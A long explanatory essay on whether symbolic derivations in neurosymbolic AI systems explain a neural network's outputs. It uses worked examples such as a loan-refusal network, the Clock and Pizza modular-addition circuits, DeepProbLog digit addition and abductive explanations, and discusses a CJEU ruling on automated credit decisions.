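# Whether symbolic reasoning over a neural network's outputs can explain why the network produced them

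## The claim and the systems it is made about

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic systems, which reason over explicit facts and rules. Many of the people who build such systems call them interpretable because of their symbolic half. For example, a hospital might use a network to read a scan and a set of written rules to turn that reading into a recommendation. On this view, anyone can find out why the system made its recommendation by reading the rules. But the rules start from the network's output, and nobody can read the network the way they can read the rules.

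### Networks and symbols

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers in it. The input, say the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, enters as a list of numbers x. A typical layer multiplies the list by a table of weights W, adds a second list b, and replaces every negative result with zero: h = max(0, Wx + b). The next layer does the same to h, and so on, sometimes through dozens of layers. A classifier usually rescales the last list so that its entries are positive and add up to one, and people read them as probabilities, for instance 0.97 for "pedestrian" and 0.03 for "no pedestrian". Training sets the weights, so nobody chooses each one for a reason that could be written down. For each example, a procedure called gradient descent measures how far the output is from the desired one and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

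An engineer with access to a network's weights can print all of them and repeat every multiplication, but the result does not give a humanly understandable reason for the output. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies on symbolic explanation in deep learning, gives three causes. First, the network's learned information is spread across a great many parameters instead of being contained in a few rules. Second, its nonlinear layers compound one another, so a small change in one place can have complicated effects elsewhere. Third, a large network can rely on correlations that predict well but mean nothing to its users, so an explanation may look plausible but miss the correlation the network relied on.

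A symbol, by contrast, is a discrete token whose meaning people have fixed, such as "diabetes" or "red light". A rule connects symbols, as in "if there is a red light, stop". A solver is a program that takes facts and rules and searches for a conclusion that follows from them, or for an assignment of values that satisfies them all. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could list the rules it had used to reach a diagnosis. Such systems proved brittle in noisy settings and could not learn from raw images or text. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes combining neural networks with symbolic systems as an attempt to let each make up for the other's weakness.

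Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, complain that authors often apply the term "neuro-symbolic" to methods with no structured symbolic framework. A chatbot does not qualify merely because its inputs and outputs are words. In what follows, the neural component is the trained network that turns raw input into outputs such as class probabilities or symbols, and the symbolic layer is the explicit rules, logic or solver that takes those outputs as its inputs.

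### Four ways of putting them together

In the simplest arrangement, a symbolic layer reasons over the network's outputs. Suppose a car's camera network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.97 and "red light" a probability of 0.03, and a rule tells the car to stop for either. If the two events are independent, the symbolic layer computes the probability that the car should stop as 1 − (1 − 0.97)(1 − 0.03), or about 0.971. "Pedestrian" and "red light" are called concepts here, meaning named intermediate symbols that the network predicts and the symbolic layer uses. The derivation is the recorded sequence of steps from those concepts to the final answer, and in this example it is little more than "pedestrian, therefore stop".

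Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, test the same design by identifying plants from photographs of their leaves. The neural component predicts the leaf's margin, shape and texture, and a decision tree from a forestry database identifies the plant from these. The neural component can be a network trained together with the program, or a large general-purpose model simply prompted for the symbols.

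In a checker, by contrast, the network supplies the answer and the symbolic layer only accepts or rejects it. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes one for drug manufacturing. When a batch of raw material turns out to be contaminated, a large language model reads the incident description, excerpts from the relevant procedures and figures on past grades, and proposes a severity grade of "minor", "major" or "critical". The symbolic layer checks that the proposal is one of those three values and that a "critical" grade triggers the mandatory notice to the regulator. If a check fails, it sends the model a new prompt naming the constraint that the proposal broke. The log then records only that the grade passed its checks, and the paper acknowledges that a well-formatted classification can be factually wrong without the process engine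 being able to detect it.

The same is true of "shields", which block unsafe actions by a robot or a software agent. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, note that a shield's guarantees rest on assumptions about perception and the environment, so a shield can approve an unsafe action if it receives a wrong description of the scene.

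Other researchers leave a trained network unchanged and fit rules to its behaviour. They search for a rule list or decision tree that gives the same outputs as the network on as many inputs as possible. This rule list or tree is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is the rate at which it agrees with the network on a stated set of inputs. *ReasonX* (2026) also works on a finished model from outside, using a logic-programming engine, separate from the black box, that lets users reason over explanations. The network does not run the rules in any of these methods. Delvecchio and his co-authors think the field is unclear on this point, and they want to separate methods that constrain an output by rules from methods that take an existing output and reconstruct a path that could plausibly have led to it.

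Rules can also act during training and then disappear. The usual recipe adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to make small:

L(θ) + λ · L_sym(θ; C)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for its ordinary error on the task, C for a set of rules, and L_sym for the degree to which the outputs break them. One of the review's toy rules is that a patient who is both diabetic and pregnant counts as high risk. Each time the network rates such a patient as low risk, the penalty grows, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce it. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task error. A larger λ makes the network follow the rules more closely, but may reduce accuracy if the rules are incomplete. With this kind of penalty, the trained system is still an ordinary network. It may break a rule on a new input, since the penalty only discourages violations during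 training, and it gives no derivation of its outputs. An engineer can check whether a given output complies, but Stan and colleagues note in their list of limitations that this certifies compliance and does not reveal internal causal mechanisms.

Real systems mix these designs, and a single step can be partly neural and partly symbolic. NLProlog, a system that proves answers from text, produces a chain of proof steps in readable predicates. But it decides whether two predicates match using a similarity score computed from text embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), and that score is opaque.

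### What the advocates claim

Stan and colleagues consider popular explanation methods, which highlight pixels or rank input features, shallow. They write that symbolic explanations "can answer the 'how' and 'why'" in a form that people understand more readily. Stein and colleagues write that when a program runs downstream of the network, users can examine the intermediate symbols, and the program "offers a faithful explanation of the output".

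D'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, goes further and wants rules about the network itself. He proposes a cycle of extracting a symbolic description from a partly trained network, reasoning about it formally, putting the corrected knowledge back, and training again. If extraction yields A → B, where A and B each stand for the activation of a set of neurons, a doctor or an engineer can ask what would happen if B were false, or what smallest change to A would bring the probability of B below 0.5. A good symbolic description, he argues, adds to "our understanding of the network's computations". But he cautions that the description holds only up to its fidelity error, and that extracting knowledge from networks as large as today's language models is "a daunting task, if not impossible", so he would extract from small parts of a network while it is still learning.

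*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2024), an earlier paper, gives a practical example of such questioning. It treats logic as a common language between people and networks. A user can query a trained model with a formula stating, for example, that the model gives the same outcome for any two people from different demographic groups who carry the same risk. The framework, Logic Tensor Networks, uses the network's values to compute how far the formula holds. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the user turns the formula into a constraint for the next round of training.

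Yang (2026) makes a more cautious version of the claim in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*. He writes that symbolic representations are "human-understandable by construction" and wants to use them as checkpoints inside a running system, where a person or a program can inspect and change a value before anything irreversible happens. In his example, a customer requests a refund, and the value at the checkpoint is the amount to be refunded. He grants that an opaque computation, such as a neural network, fills in the value at each checkpoint.

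Much of the interest in these explanations is practical. Engineers want to debug systems. If a system names the wrong plant, they can check whether it misread the leaf or the decision tree was at fault, and correct the symbol by hand. People affected by decisions want to contest them. American credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal even when a complex algorithm made it, and the European Union's data protection regulation requires meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions. Regulators and quality managers want assurance, which in drug manufacturing means a complete and tamper-proof audit trail. Stan and colleagues suggest logging which rules fired and which constraints failed for every decision.

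These needs call for different kinds of explanation. An auditor checking that no refund exceeded the limit needs only the amount of each refund and the limit, not how the network arrived at the amount. But a loan applicant may be refused by a rule because a network labelled her "unstable income". She can read the rule, but she wants to know what in her file produced the label.

### The argument laid out

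Write g for the neural component and R for the symbolic layer. For an input x the network produces symbols s = g(x), and the symbolic layer produces the answer y = R(s). The claim that the derivation explains the network then needs four premises:

1. The symbolic steps are readable.
2. The final answer follows from the network's outputs by those steps.
3. The symbols mean what their labels say.
4. Showing how the answer follows from the outputs shows why the network produced them.

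Readability is a matter of degree. Stan and colleagues say that symbolic form alone does not guarantee readability, which also depends on the size of the rule set, the logical format and the naming of the terms. Modern solvers handle problems with millions of variables, and a derivation on that scale may be correct in every line but useless to a human reader. Marra and colleagues therefore call neurosymbolic models interpretable by design only where the complexity of the reasoning is bounded.

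Whether the answer follows from the outputs depends on the system's design. With a downstream reasoner, it does, because y is whatever R computes from s. With a checker, only the verdict "accepted" follows by the rules. A surrogate's rules lead to the surrogate's own answer, and how often that matches the network's answer depends on the surrogate's fidelity. A penalty used in training provides no steps from the outputs to the answer. The argument is therefore most likely to succeed for a reasoner downstream of the network.

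For a system to be "interpretable by design", Marra and colleagues also require the premise about labels, that a symbol has the same meaning in the neural and symbolic parts. A network trained only on correct final answers may apply the label "pedestrian" to something else. Stan and colleagues say that aligning concepts with a network's representations is often the bottleneck.

Premise 4 is the contested step. The other three premises concern the rules and the meaning of the symbols that the rules work on, while premise 4 concerns g, whose output the derivation takes as its starting point. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) points out that handing part of a task to a symbolic component leaves the neural component with smaller, more focused jobs, which permits simpler networks that are easier to analyse formally. This gives premise 4 some support, because less remains to explain.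 But the paper's method explains the symbolic component first, and then computes a separate explanation for each neural output that matters. This second explanation is a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee that output. It would be unnecessary if the derivation had already shown why the network produced its outputs. The review by Stan and colleagues likewise allows that neural modules inside a symbolic system may need their own explanations when someone audits them independently.

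Marra and colleagues state the limit most directly, in a paper that came out of a workshop on neurosymbolic methods and argues for the field. They write that explanations drawn from an explicit symbolic layer are faithful to the symbolic computation but "do not by themselves explain how the neural component produced its symbols". For that they suggest other tools, such as tracing circuits inside the network. Still, their sentence is about how the network produced its symbols, while premise 4 is about why. A defender could reply that someone who asks why a network said "stop" wants grounds for stopping, not an account of the network's arithmetic. Whether that reply works depends on which of several meanings "why" has in the question.

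## What it means to ask why a network produced an output

Asking why a network produced an output can mean at least four different things, which are easiest to tell apart in a system small enough to write out in full. Suppose a lender's neural component receives an applicant's income for last month and this month, and attaches the concept "unstable income" when the two differ by more than 1,500 euros. The symbolic layer's only rule is to refuse any loan above 5,000 euros to an applicant with unstable income. An applicant who earned 3,000 euros last month and 1,000 this month asks for 8,000 euros, and the system refuses her.

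### Four true answers to one applicant

If she asks why, a clerk can show her the rule that the lender does not lend more than 5,000 euros to people with unstable income. Her income is unstable, and she asked for more than that. This answers the justification question, which is whether the output follows from accepted facts and rules. The clerk needs only the derivation, because it contains exactly these steps.

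She may instead want to know what would have got her the loan. This is the dependence question, which is about what features of the input would have to change for the output to change. The system would have granted the loan if she had earned between 1,500 and 4,500 euros this month, or if she had earned 2,500 euros or less last month, because the gap would then have been small enough. No one could infer from the rule that earning less last month would have helped her.

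An engineer debugging the network asks the mechanism question: which internal steps turned this input into this output? Here one unit computes how much the income rose, max(0, 1,000 − 3,000) = 0, and another computes how much it fell, max(0, 3,000 − 1,000) = 2,000. The next layer adds the two results and compares the sum with 1,500. Nobody can list every step like this in a large network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes the aim as explaining how a model transforms and combines information across its layers. Researchers usually do this by finding a circuit, a set of interacting components that produce a particular behaviour.

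The origin question is what in the training made the network behave this way. Suppose clerks used to tick a box marked "unstable" on every file where income had changed sharply, up or down. The lender trained the network on those files, and gradient descent adjusted the weights until the network reproduced the ticks. As a result, the network treats a pay rise of 2,000 euros like a pay cut of the same size.

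Each of these answers can change while others stay the same. If an engineer had typed in the same weights by hand, the network would have a different origin but the same mechanism. If a different network attached "unstable income" to everyone in the applicant's postcode, the derivation would be identical, but she would have to move to another postcode to get the loan. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model relied on or did, so it can be faithful about one of the four questions and be wrong about another, or not address it.

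### Contrasts, causes and levels

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen held that someone who asks why has in mind a contrast, meaning something that might have happened instead, and a kind of factor that would count as an answer. The applicant may be asking why the lender refused her and not her neighbour, and then the answer is the difference in their incomes. Or she may be asking why it refused her 8,000 euros when it would have lent her 4,000, and then the answer is the limit in the rule. Van Fraassen illustrated the kind of factor with a father who asks his son why the porch light is on. The son truthfully replies that the switch is closed and current is reaching the bulb, but the father was asking why someone had turned the light on, and the answer to that is that guests were coming.

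James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) ties causal explanation to intervention. Roughly, a factor explains an outcome if changing the factor would change the outcome, provided the change affects the outcome only through that factor. On this account, the dependence question and the mechanism question are both causal, but the first involves changing the incomes on the form and the second involves changing a unit inside the network.

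The derivation also passes Woodward's test for the steps it covers. If someone deletes the label "unstable income" and changes nothing else, the system grants the loan. So when the symbolic layer actually computes the answer, the derivation both justifies the refusal and correctly describes the last part of what caused it. But that part begins at the label, after the network has finished running.

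The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information: what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. The lender's network measures how much an income changed. It does this by computing the rise and the fall separately and adding them, and a computer chip does the arithmetic. Two people who disagree about whether two networks work the same way may be thinking of different levels.

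Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* draws the best-known distinction in machine learning, between transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person could work through every calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. Looser senses require that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood. Post-hoc explanation concerns what else one can learn from a trained model, for instance from a verbal account, a highlighted image or a list of similar cases. Lipton accepts that such explanations can be useful without showing how the model works. He adds that people may explain their own decisions in the same way, since they may decide by one process and explain by another.

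### The argument from identical outputs

Premise 4 was that showing how the answer follows from the network's outputs shows why the network produced them. The main argument against it needs only a second network for the same lender. Write t for this month's income and l for last month's. The original network computes

max(0, t − l) + max(0, l − t)

and the replacement computes

2 · max(0, t − l) − max(0, t) + max(0, l).

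For the applicant, the original network computes 0 + 2,000 and the replacement computes 0 − 1,000 + 3,000, so both give 2,000. They agree on every other pair of incomes too. Because incomes are never negative, both formulas reduce to t − l if t is larger and to l − t otherwise. But the original has a unit that is active only when income has fallen, while the replacement has no such unit and computes the size of a fall only in the last step, by subtracting one income from the other.

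The argument then runs as follows.

1. Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still reach it by different internal steps.
2. A method that takes only inputs and outputs as its data receives the same data from both networks, so it has no basis for giving different accounts of them.
3. The mechanism question has a different answer for each network.
4. So the method cannot answer the mechanism question. Its account may happen to fit one of the networks, but nothing in its data can show which.

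Collecting more outputs does not help, because the two networks produce the same output for every input. A more elaborate logic or a faster solver does not help either, because the method is limited by the data it starts with.

The argument does not affect the justification question, because whether the refusal follows from the label and the rule does not depend on how the label was produced. The defender at the end of the previous section, who said that a person asking why a car stopped wants grounds for stopping, is asking this question. Premise 4 can stand for it, provided that the symbols are labeled correctly. In principle, the dependence question can also still be answered, since it is about how outputs vary with inputs, and the two networks are identical in this respect. But answering it requires seeing what the network does with changed inputs, and a derivation records what happened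 to only one input. The outputs cannot settle the origin question any more than the mechanism question, since clerks' files and hand-typed weights can lead to the same outputs.

### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses a thought experiment to illustrate the same gap between behaviour and process. Block was arguing against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, so he imagined programmers listing all of those in which one party's contributions are sensible. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the questioner types again, the machine searches for conversations that begin with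 all three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. Block wrote that such a machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would hold a sensible conversation on any subject.

A smaller example of his fits the four questions even better. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. He copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other, so the two are unknowingly playing each other. Because the moves are good, a commentator could soundly justify every one of them from the position on the board. But that justification would be completely wrong as an account of how Jones arrived at them.

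Block thought some inner differences were irrelevant to intelligence. If we met Martians who behaved as we do but whose minds worked on other principles, he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes his conclusion about the machine, attributing its lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. That dispute is about what intelligence requires, but the argument against premise 4 needs only the weaker point that looking up a reply and working one out are different processes, which both sides can accept.

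A better objection is that nobody could build the machine, because the list of conversations would be far too long to store. A real network has a limited number of weights, and training might push every network towards the same compact solution. If so, one could infer the mechanism from the outputs together with this general fact about training. Philosophical argument cannot settle whether training does this, but experiments on small networks provide relevant evidence.

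### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers on a dial. On a clock, six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, written 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). The experiments used a dial of 59 numbers, which gives 3,481 possible sums, but a dial of twelve is enough to show what the networks did. Different networks gave correct answers by different procedures, and the paper describes two of them in detail.

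In both procedures, the network first represents each number as a list of coordinates called an embedding. Training arranges these embeddings so that the numbers lie on a circle. With twelve numbers on the circle, neighbours are 30 degrees apart, so 8 lies at 240 degrees and 6 at 180 degrees.

The Clock procedure adds the angles to get 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network holds only the cosine and sine of each angle, so it has to use the rule cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B and the matching rule for sines. For 8 and 6, the cosine is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees. This step multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other.

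The Pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies inside the circle in the direction of 7, and 7 + 7 = 14, which is 2 on the dial. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the same direction. The midpoint of 0 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1, and 1 + 1 is also 2. So all pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on one straight line, which runs from 7 through the centre to 1. Each possible sum has its own line. Together the lines divide the dial into slices, and the network in effect finds the line closest to the midpoint. This requires averages and absolute values but no multiplication of one input by the other. A network can compute an absolute value with two units, as the lender's original network did with the change in income.

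The Pizza procedure works poorly on numbers that sit opposite each other on the dial. On a dial of 12, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the circle, although 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10. On a dial of 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and a midpoint near the centre is easy to misread. The trained network compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle was not nearly opposite on another.

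### How the researchers told them apart

Before it gives an answer, each network computes a score for every candidate, and the highest score wins. If A, B and C are the angles of the two inputs and the candidate, the idealised scores on one circle are

Clock: cos(A + B − C)

Pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| · cos(A + B − C)

For the correct candidate, A + B − C is zero or a full turn, so its cosine is 1 and its Clock score is always 1. Its Pizza score shrinks as the two inputs move apart. For example, 7 + 7, 8 + 6 and 9 + 5 all give the answer 2, but the Pizza scores for that answer are 1, 0.87 and 0.5.

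Zhong and colleagues turned this difference into a measure called distance irrelevance, which they calculate using only output scores. It compares how much the correct answer's score varies among input pairs the same distance apart with how much it varies across all pairs. A value near 0 means that the distance between the inputs largely determines the score, as in the Pizza procedure.

Their other tests require access to the inside of the network. Gradient symmetricity compares how the score responds to slight changes in the first number's embedding and in the second's. The Pizza procedure treats the two inputs alike, while the multiplication in the Clock procedure generally makes the responses differ. Circle isolation removes everything from the embeddings except one or a few circles and runs the network again.

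| Test | What it uses | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | output scores | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | embeddings and gradients | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | edited embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

When only one circle was left, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network failed completely at particular distances between the inputs, as the procedure predicts. The Pizza formula then accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

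These results show that step 2 of the argument depends on what counts as an output. The final answers alone cannot distinguish the two networks, because both are always right, but the full scores on all 3,481 sums can, at least once the two formulas are available for comparison. The scores are evidence about the mechanism, but they do not prove what it is. If an engineer added a last step that replaced the highest score with 1 and all others with 0, every answer would stay the same and there would be nothing left for distance irrelevance to measure. A symbolic layer that receives only the network's chosen symbol already lacks the information in the scores. The lender's two networks have identical scores as well as identical answers, so even the full scores cannot distinguish them.

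The experiments also count against the idea that training leads every network to the same solution. The Pizza network in the table was a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, but the researchers had held its attention constant. Attention is the component that lets the network multiply quantities it computes from different inputs. When the researchers gradually increased attention from zero, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some may have combined the two methods. The embeddings formed circles in only about a third of the one-layer transformers. In the others they lay along lines or more complicated curves, and the paper leaves a detailed analysis of those networks to later work.

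### Whether the two procedures are really different

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reply that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists.

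A dial of 59 numbers cannot be split this way, because 59 is prime. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks do something similar with approximate groups. Each neuron in the first layer is active only when the correct answer belongs to a certain set of numbers, which are neighbours if one moves around the dial in steps of a fixed size. Neurons with other step sizes respond to other sets, and when the last layer adds their contributions, the correct answer gets the highest total. The number of step sizes needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the dial.

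McCracken and colleagues tested this on plain networks and transformers with one to four layers. In nearly all the one-layer networks, a simple wave described each neuron's response well, and replacing neurons with fitted waves generally left the accuracy intact. The later layers of transformers needed a more complicated wave. On a dial of 66, which does divide evenly, the networks tended to learn the exact groups of the original theorem. McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that search a network of roads in the same order. One program stores its to-do list as a linked list and the other as a queue, so the compiled code differs, but a programmer would say that both run the same search.

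If McCracken and colleagues are right, whether two networks use different mechanisms depends on the level of description. They place the solution the networks share at Marr's computational level, which describes what problem a system solves. That seems too high, since a stored table of all 3,481 sums solves the same problem without any waves or groups. The shared solution looks more like a broad description of the procedure. Zhong and colleagues also used "Pizza" somewhat broadly. They identified it by the pattern in the scores, and the circuit they found in a real network was more complicated than their worked example.

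The reply does not rescue premise 4, though, because McCracken and colleagues found the common algorithm by examining neurons. The outputs alone would have fitted the stored table equally well, so they do not show which mechanism the network uses, even at the more abstract level. The finer level also still matters, because someone who wants to know which sums will fail when part of the network is damaged has to know whether it runs Clock or Pizza.

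Even full access to a network's internals may not give a unique answer to the mechanism question. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and more than one algorithm matched the internal quantities in causal tests. Still, inspecting or changing internal quantities can at least rule out some accounts that fit every output.

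### When dependence is what matters

Many people who ask why a network produced an output are not interested in its circuits. Lipton mentions a refused loan applicant who wants to strengthen her next application, or to contest a false premise in the hope of overturning the decision. She needs to know what the decision depended on. The lender's two networks are equivalent for her because they give identical outputs, so any change to her income that would have satisfied one would have satisfied the other. On this view, the argument from identical outputs is sound but irrelevant to most of the people these systems affect.

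The view is right about the applicant, but it does not hold for everyone. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The dependence was real, but it probably arose because asthma patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have taken that treatment away. To see this danger, the hospital would need to know where the pattern came from as well as what it was.

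Courts sometimes have to decide what kind of explanation a person is owed for an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a dispute that began when a mobile operator, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight in her score, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. Yet the assessment the operator received rated her as not creditworthy. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

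The Court interpreted the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in European data protection law. It held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that complexity did not justify withholding one. But neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. For this kind of profiling, it said, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats this point and adds that she must be able to understand which of her data were used and how.

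In the terms used here, the Court came closest to requiring an answer to the dependence question. It held that reciting the full mechanism does not meet the duty, and the words "actually applied" exclude a justification, however respectable, that played no part in the decision. If a lender used a symbolic layer, the derivation would show the applicant that her income counted as unstable and that the rule then required a refusal. It would not show which of her data produced the label, and the lender would still owe her that account if the judgment applies to such a system as it did to the credit score.

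## What a symbolic derivation explains, and how far it can be carried back into the network

Treating a derivation as an explanation depends on the premise that the final answer follows from the network's outputs by the recorded steps. A standard exercise in the field, adding two handwritten digits, is small enough that we can check this premise in full.

### Adding two handwritten digits

DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with neural networks, handles the exercise as follows. A network looks at each image separately and gives every digit a probability. Suppose it reads the first image as a 3 with probability 0.9 or a 5 with probability 0.1, and the second as a 4 with probability 0.8 or a 2 with probability 0.2. The symbolic layer has a single rule, which is that the answer is the sum of the two digits. It lists every pair of readings, multiplies the two probabilities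 on the assumption that the readings are independent, and adds up the pairs that have the same sum:

P(sum = 7) = P(3) · P(4) + P(5) · P(2) = 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74

The other two pairs, 3 + 2 and 5 + 4, give the sum 5 a probability of 0.18 and the sum 9 a probability of 0.08. The system therefore answers 7.

Anyone can check from the derivation that 7 follows, and that almost all the support for it comes from reading the digits as 3 and 4. They can also work out that if someone told the system the second digit was certainly a 2, the sum 5 would have a probability of 0.9 and the sum 7 only 0.1. But the derivation doesn't explain why the network gave 3 a probability of 0.9. It would be the same whether the network responded to the shape of the strokes or to a speck of dirt that happened to appear on many of the threes in its training images.

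The steps in a derivation are the ones the program actually took, which may differ from what probability theory prescribes. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, explain that DeepProbLog considers every way of reaching an answer, which takes a great deal of computation as the combinations multiply. Scallop, a similar system, keeps only the k most probable ways of reaching each answer, which can change the result. Suppose a program adds the digits shown in two images. The network gives the first image probabilities of 0.4 for 1, 0.35 for 2 and 0.25 for 3, and gives the second 0.6 for 1 and 0.4 for 2. The most probable sum is 3, with a total probability of 0.37 (0.16 from 1 + 2 and 0.21 from 2 + 1). With k = 1, the program counts only the 0.21, so it chooses 2, which has a probability of 0.24. Either way,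 the answer follows from the network's readings and the value of k. Richards and colleagues found that k had little or no effect on their measures of robustness and reliability across many tasks.

Their comparison of neurosymbolic systems with ordinary networks also shows how easily the remaining gap can be overlooked. They measured robustness by attacking the systems and corrupting their inputs, but they ranked a system as more interpretable if it had some intermediate representation and a trace of how it reached its answer. Neurosymbolic systems have both by design, so they rank higher even if no one has examined whether the trace explains the symbols it starts from.

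### Finding the symbol that went wrong

A derivation is most useful when an answer is wrong. Stein and colleagues gave Google's Gemini model a picture of coloured solids and asked what material a certain green cylinder was made of. The model described the objects in symbols, and a program worked out the answer "rubber" from these descriptions, but the cylinder was metal. The researchers checked the symbols and found that the model had labelled the cylinder as rubber, so the error was in that one symbol and not in the program. On a test about family relationships, the program failed instead. The model extracted the right facts from a short story, but the program could not deduce the relationship from them.

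An engineer who knows which part failed can see what to repair. Marra and colleagues add that users might retrain the network on the corrected symbol so that it does not repeat the mistake. Yang also sees a benefit for accountability, since an inspector can trace a bad outcome to the step that caused it instead of blaming the whole system.

The trace ends at the word "rubber", though. Stein and colleagues remark that the cylinder's material is hard to tell, but they learned that by looking at the picture. To prevent similar mistakes, an engineer would want to know whether the lighting, the colour or something else in the picture misled the model, and the derivation doesn't show this.

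### What a checker's proof explains

A checker's proof starts even later, after the network has supplied the whole answer. Suppose a car's network proposes to accelerate, and a shield rejects the proposal because its rules forbid accelerating towards a pedestrian. The proof cites the rule and the pedestrian, which fully explains the rejection but not why the network proposed to accelerate. Marra and colleagues note that such a layer can also repair an output. If the shield orders the car to brake instead, its proof explains the braking, because the shield chose it, but the network's original proposal remains unexplained.

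A symbolic check explains less when it accepts an output than when it rejects one. In the drug-manufacturing system described earlier, the grades "minor" and "major" would both have passed the checks, so a record that "major" passed cannot explain why the model chose it over "minor", which is probably what a quality manager wants to know.

Rombach and colleagues, who describe that system, separate three things an auditor needs to know: why the process reached a certain activity at that point, which the process rules explain; what evidence the model considered and how it reached its judgement; and whether the formal constraints were satisfied. They write that no single technique covers all three, and they propose audit documents that combine the different records and state how faithful each one is. For the model's judgement, they would use its written reasoning and scores for the pieces of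 evidence, though the reliability of both is a separate matter.

Shields can have a larger role if engineers switch them on during training, as Marra and colleagues suggest for situations where trial and error would be dangerous. The shield's interventions then partly answer the origin question, because they determined which actions the network could try. But the log of a single decision made years later would not show this influence.

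### Reasoning about the whole network

Defenders of symbolic explanation can also apply logic to the network itself, rather than only to its outputs. The network is a formula, and a unit that computes max(0, z) gives z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, which a solver can treat as two cases. An engineer can therefore give the solver the entire network as a list of constraints and ask whether any input of a certain kind leads to a certain output.

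Researchers in formal explainability use this to compute abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the output, whatever the other features are. If v is the actual input and g is the network, a set E of features qualifies when the following holds for every possible input x:

if x_i = v_i for every feature i in E, then g(x) = g(v)

The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. Because a guarantee over all possible inputs is demanding, researchers often require it only for inputs near v, where every feature is within ε of its value in v.

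The lender's network shows how much depends on ε. It attaches the label "unstable income" when two months' incomes differ by more than 1,500 euros. The applicant earned 3,000 euros last month and 1,000 this month.

- If the incomes can take any value, the explanation contains both, because a large enough change in either one could remove the label.
- If each income can vary by at most 300 euros, last month's income is enough. With that fixed at 3,000 and this month's anywhere between 700 and 1,300, the gap is at least 1,700. This month's income would do equally well, so there are two minimal explanations and no reason to prefer either.
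- If each income can vary by at most 200 euros, the gap never falls below 1,600, and the explanation is empty.

All of these are correct explanations of one label from one network.

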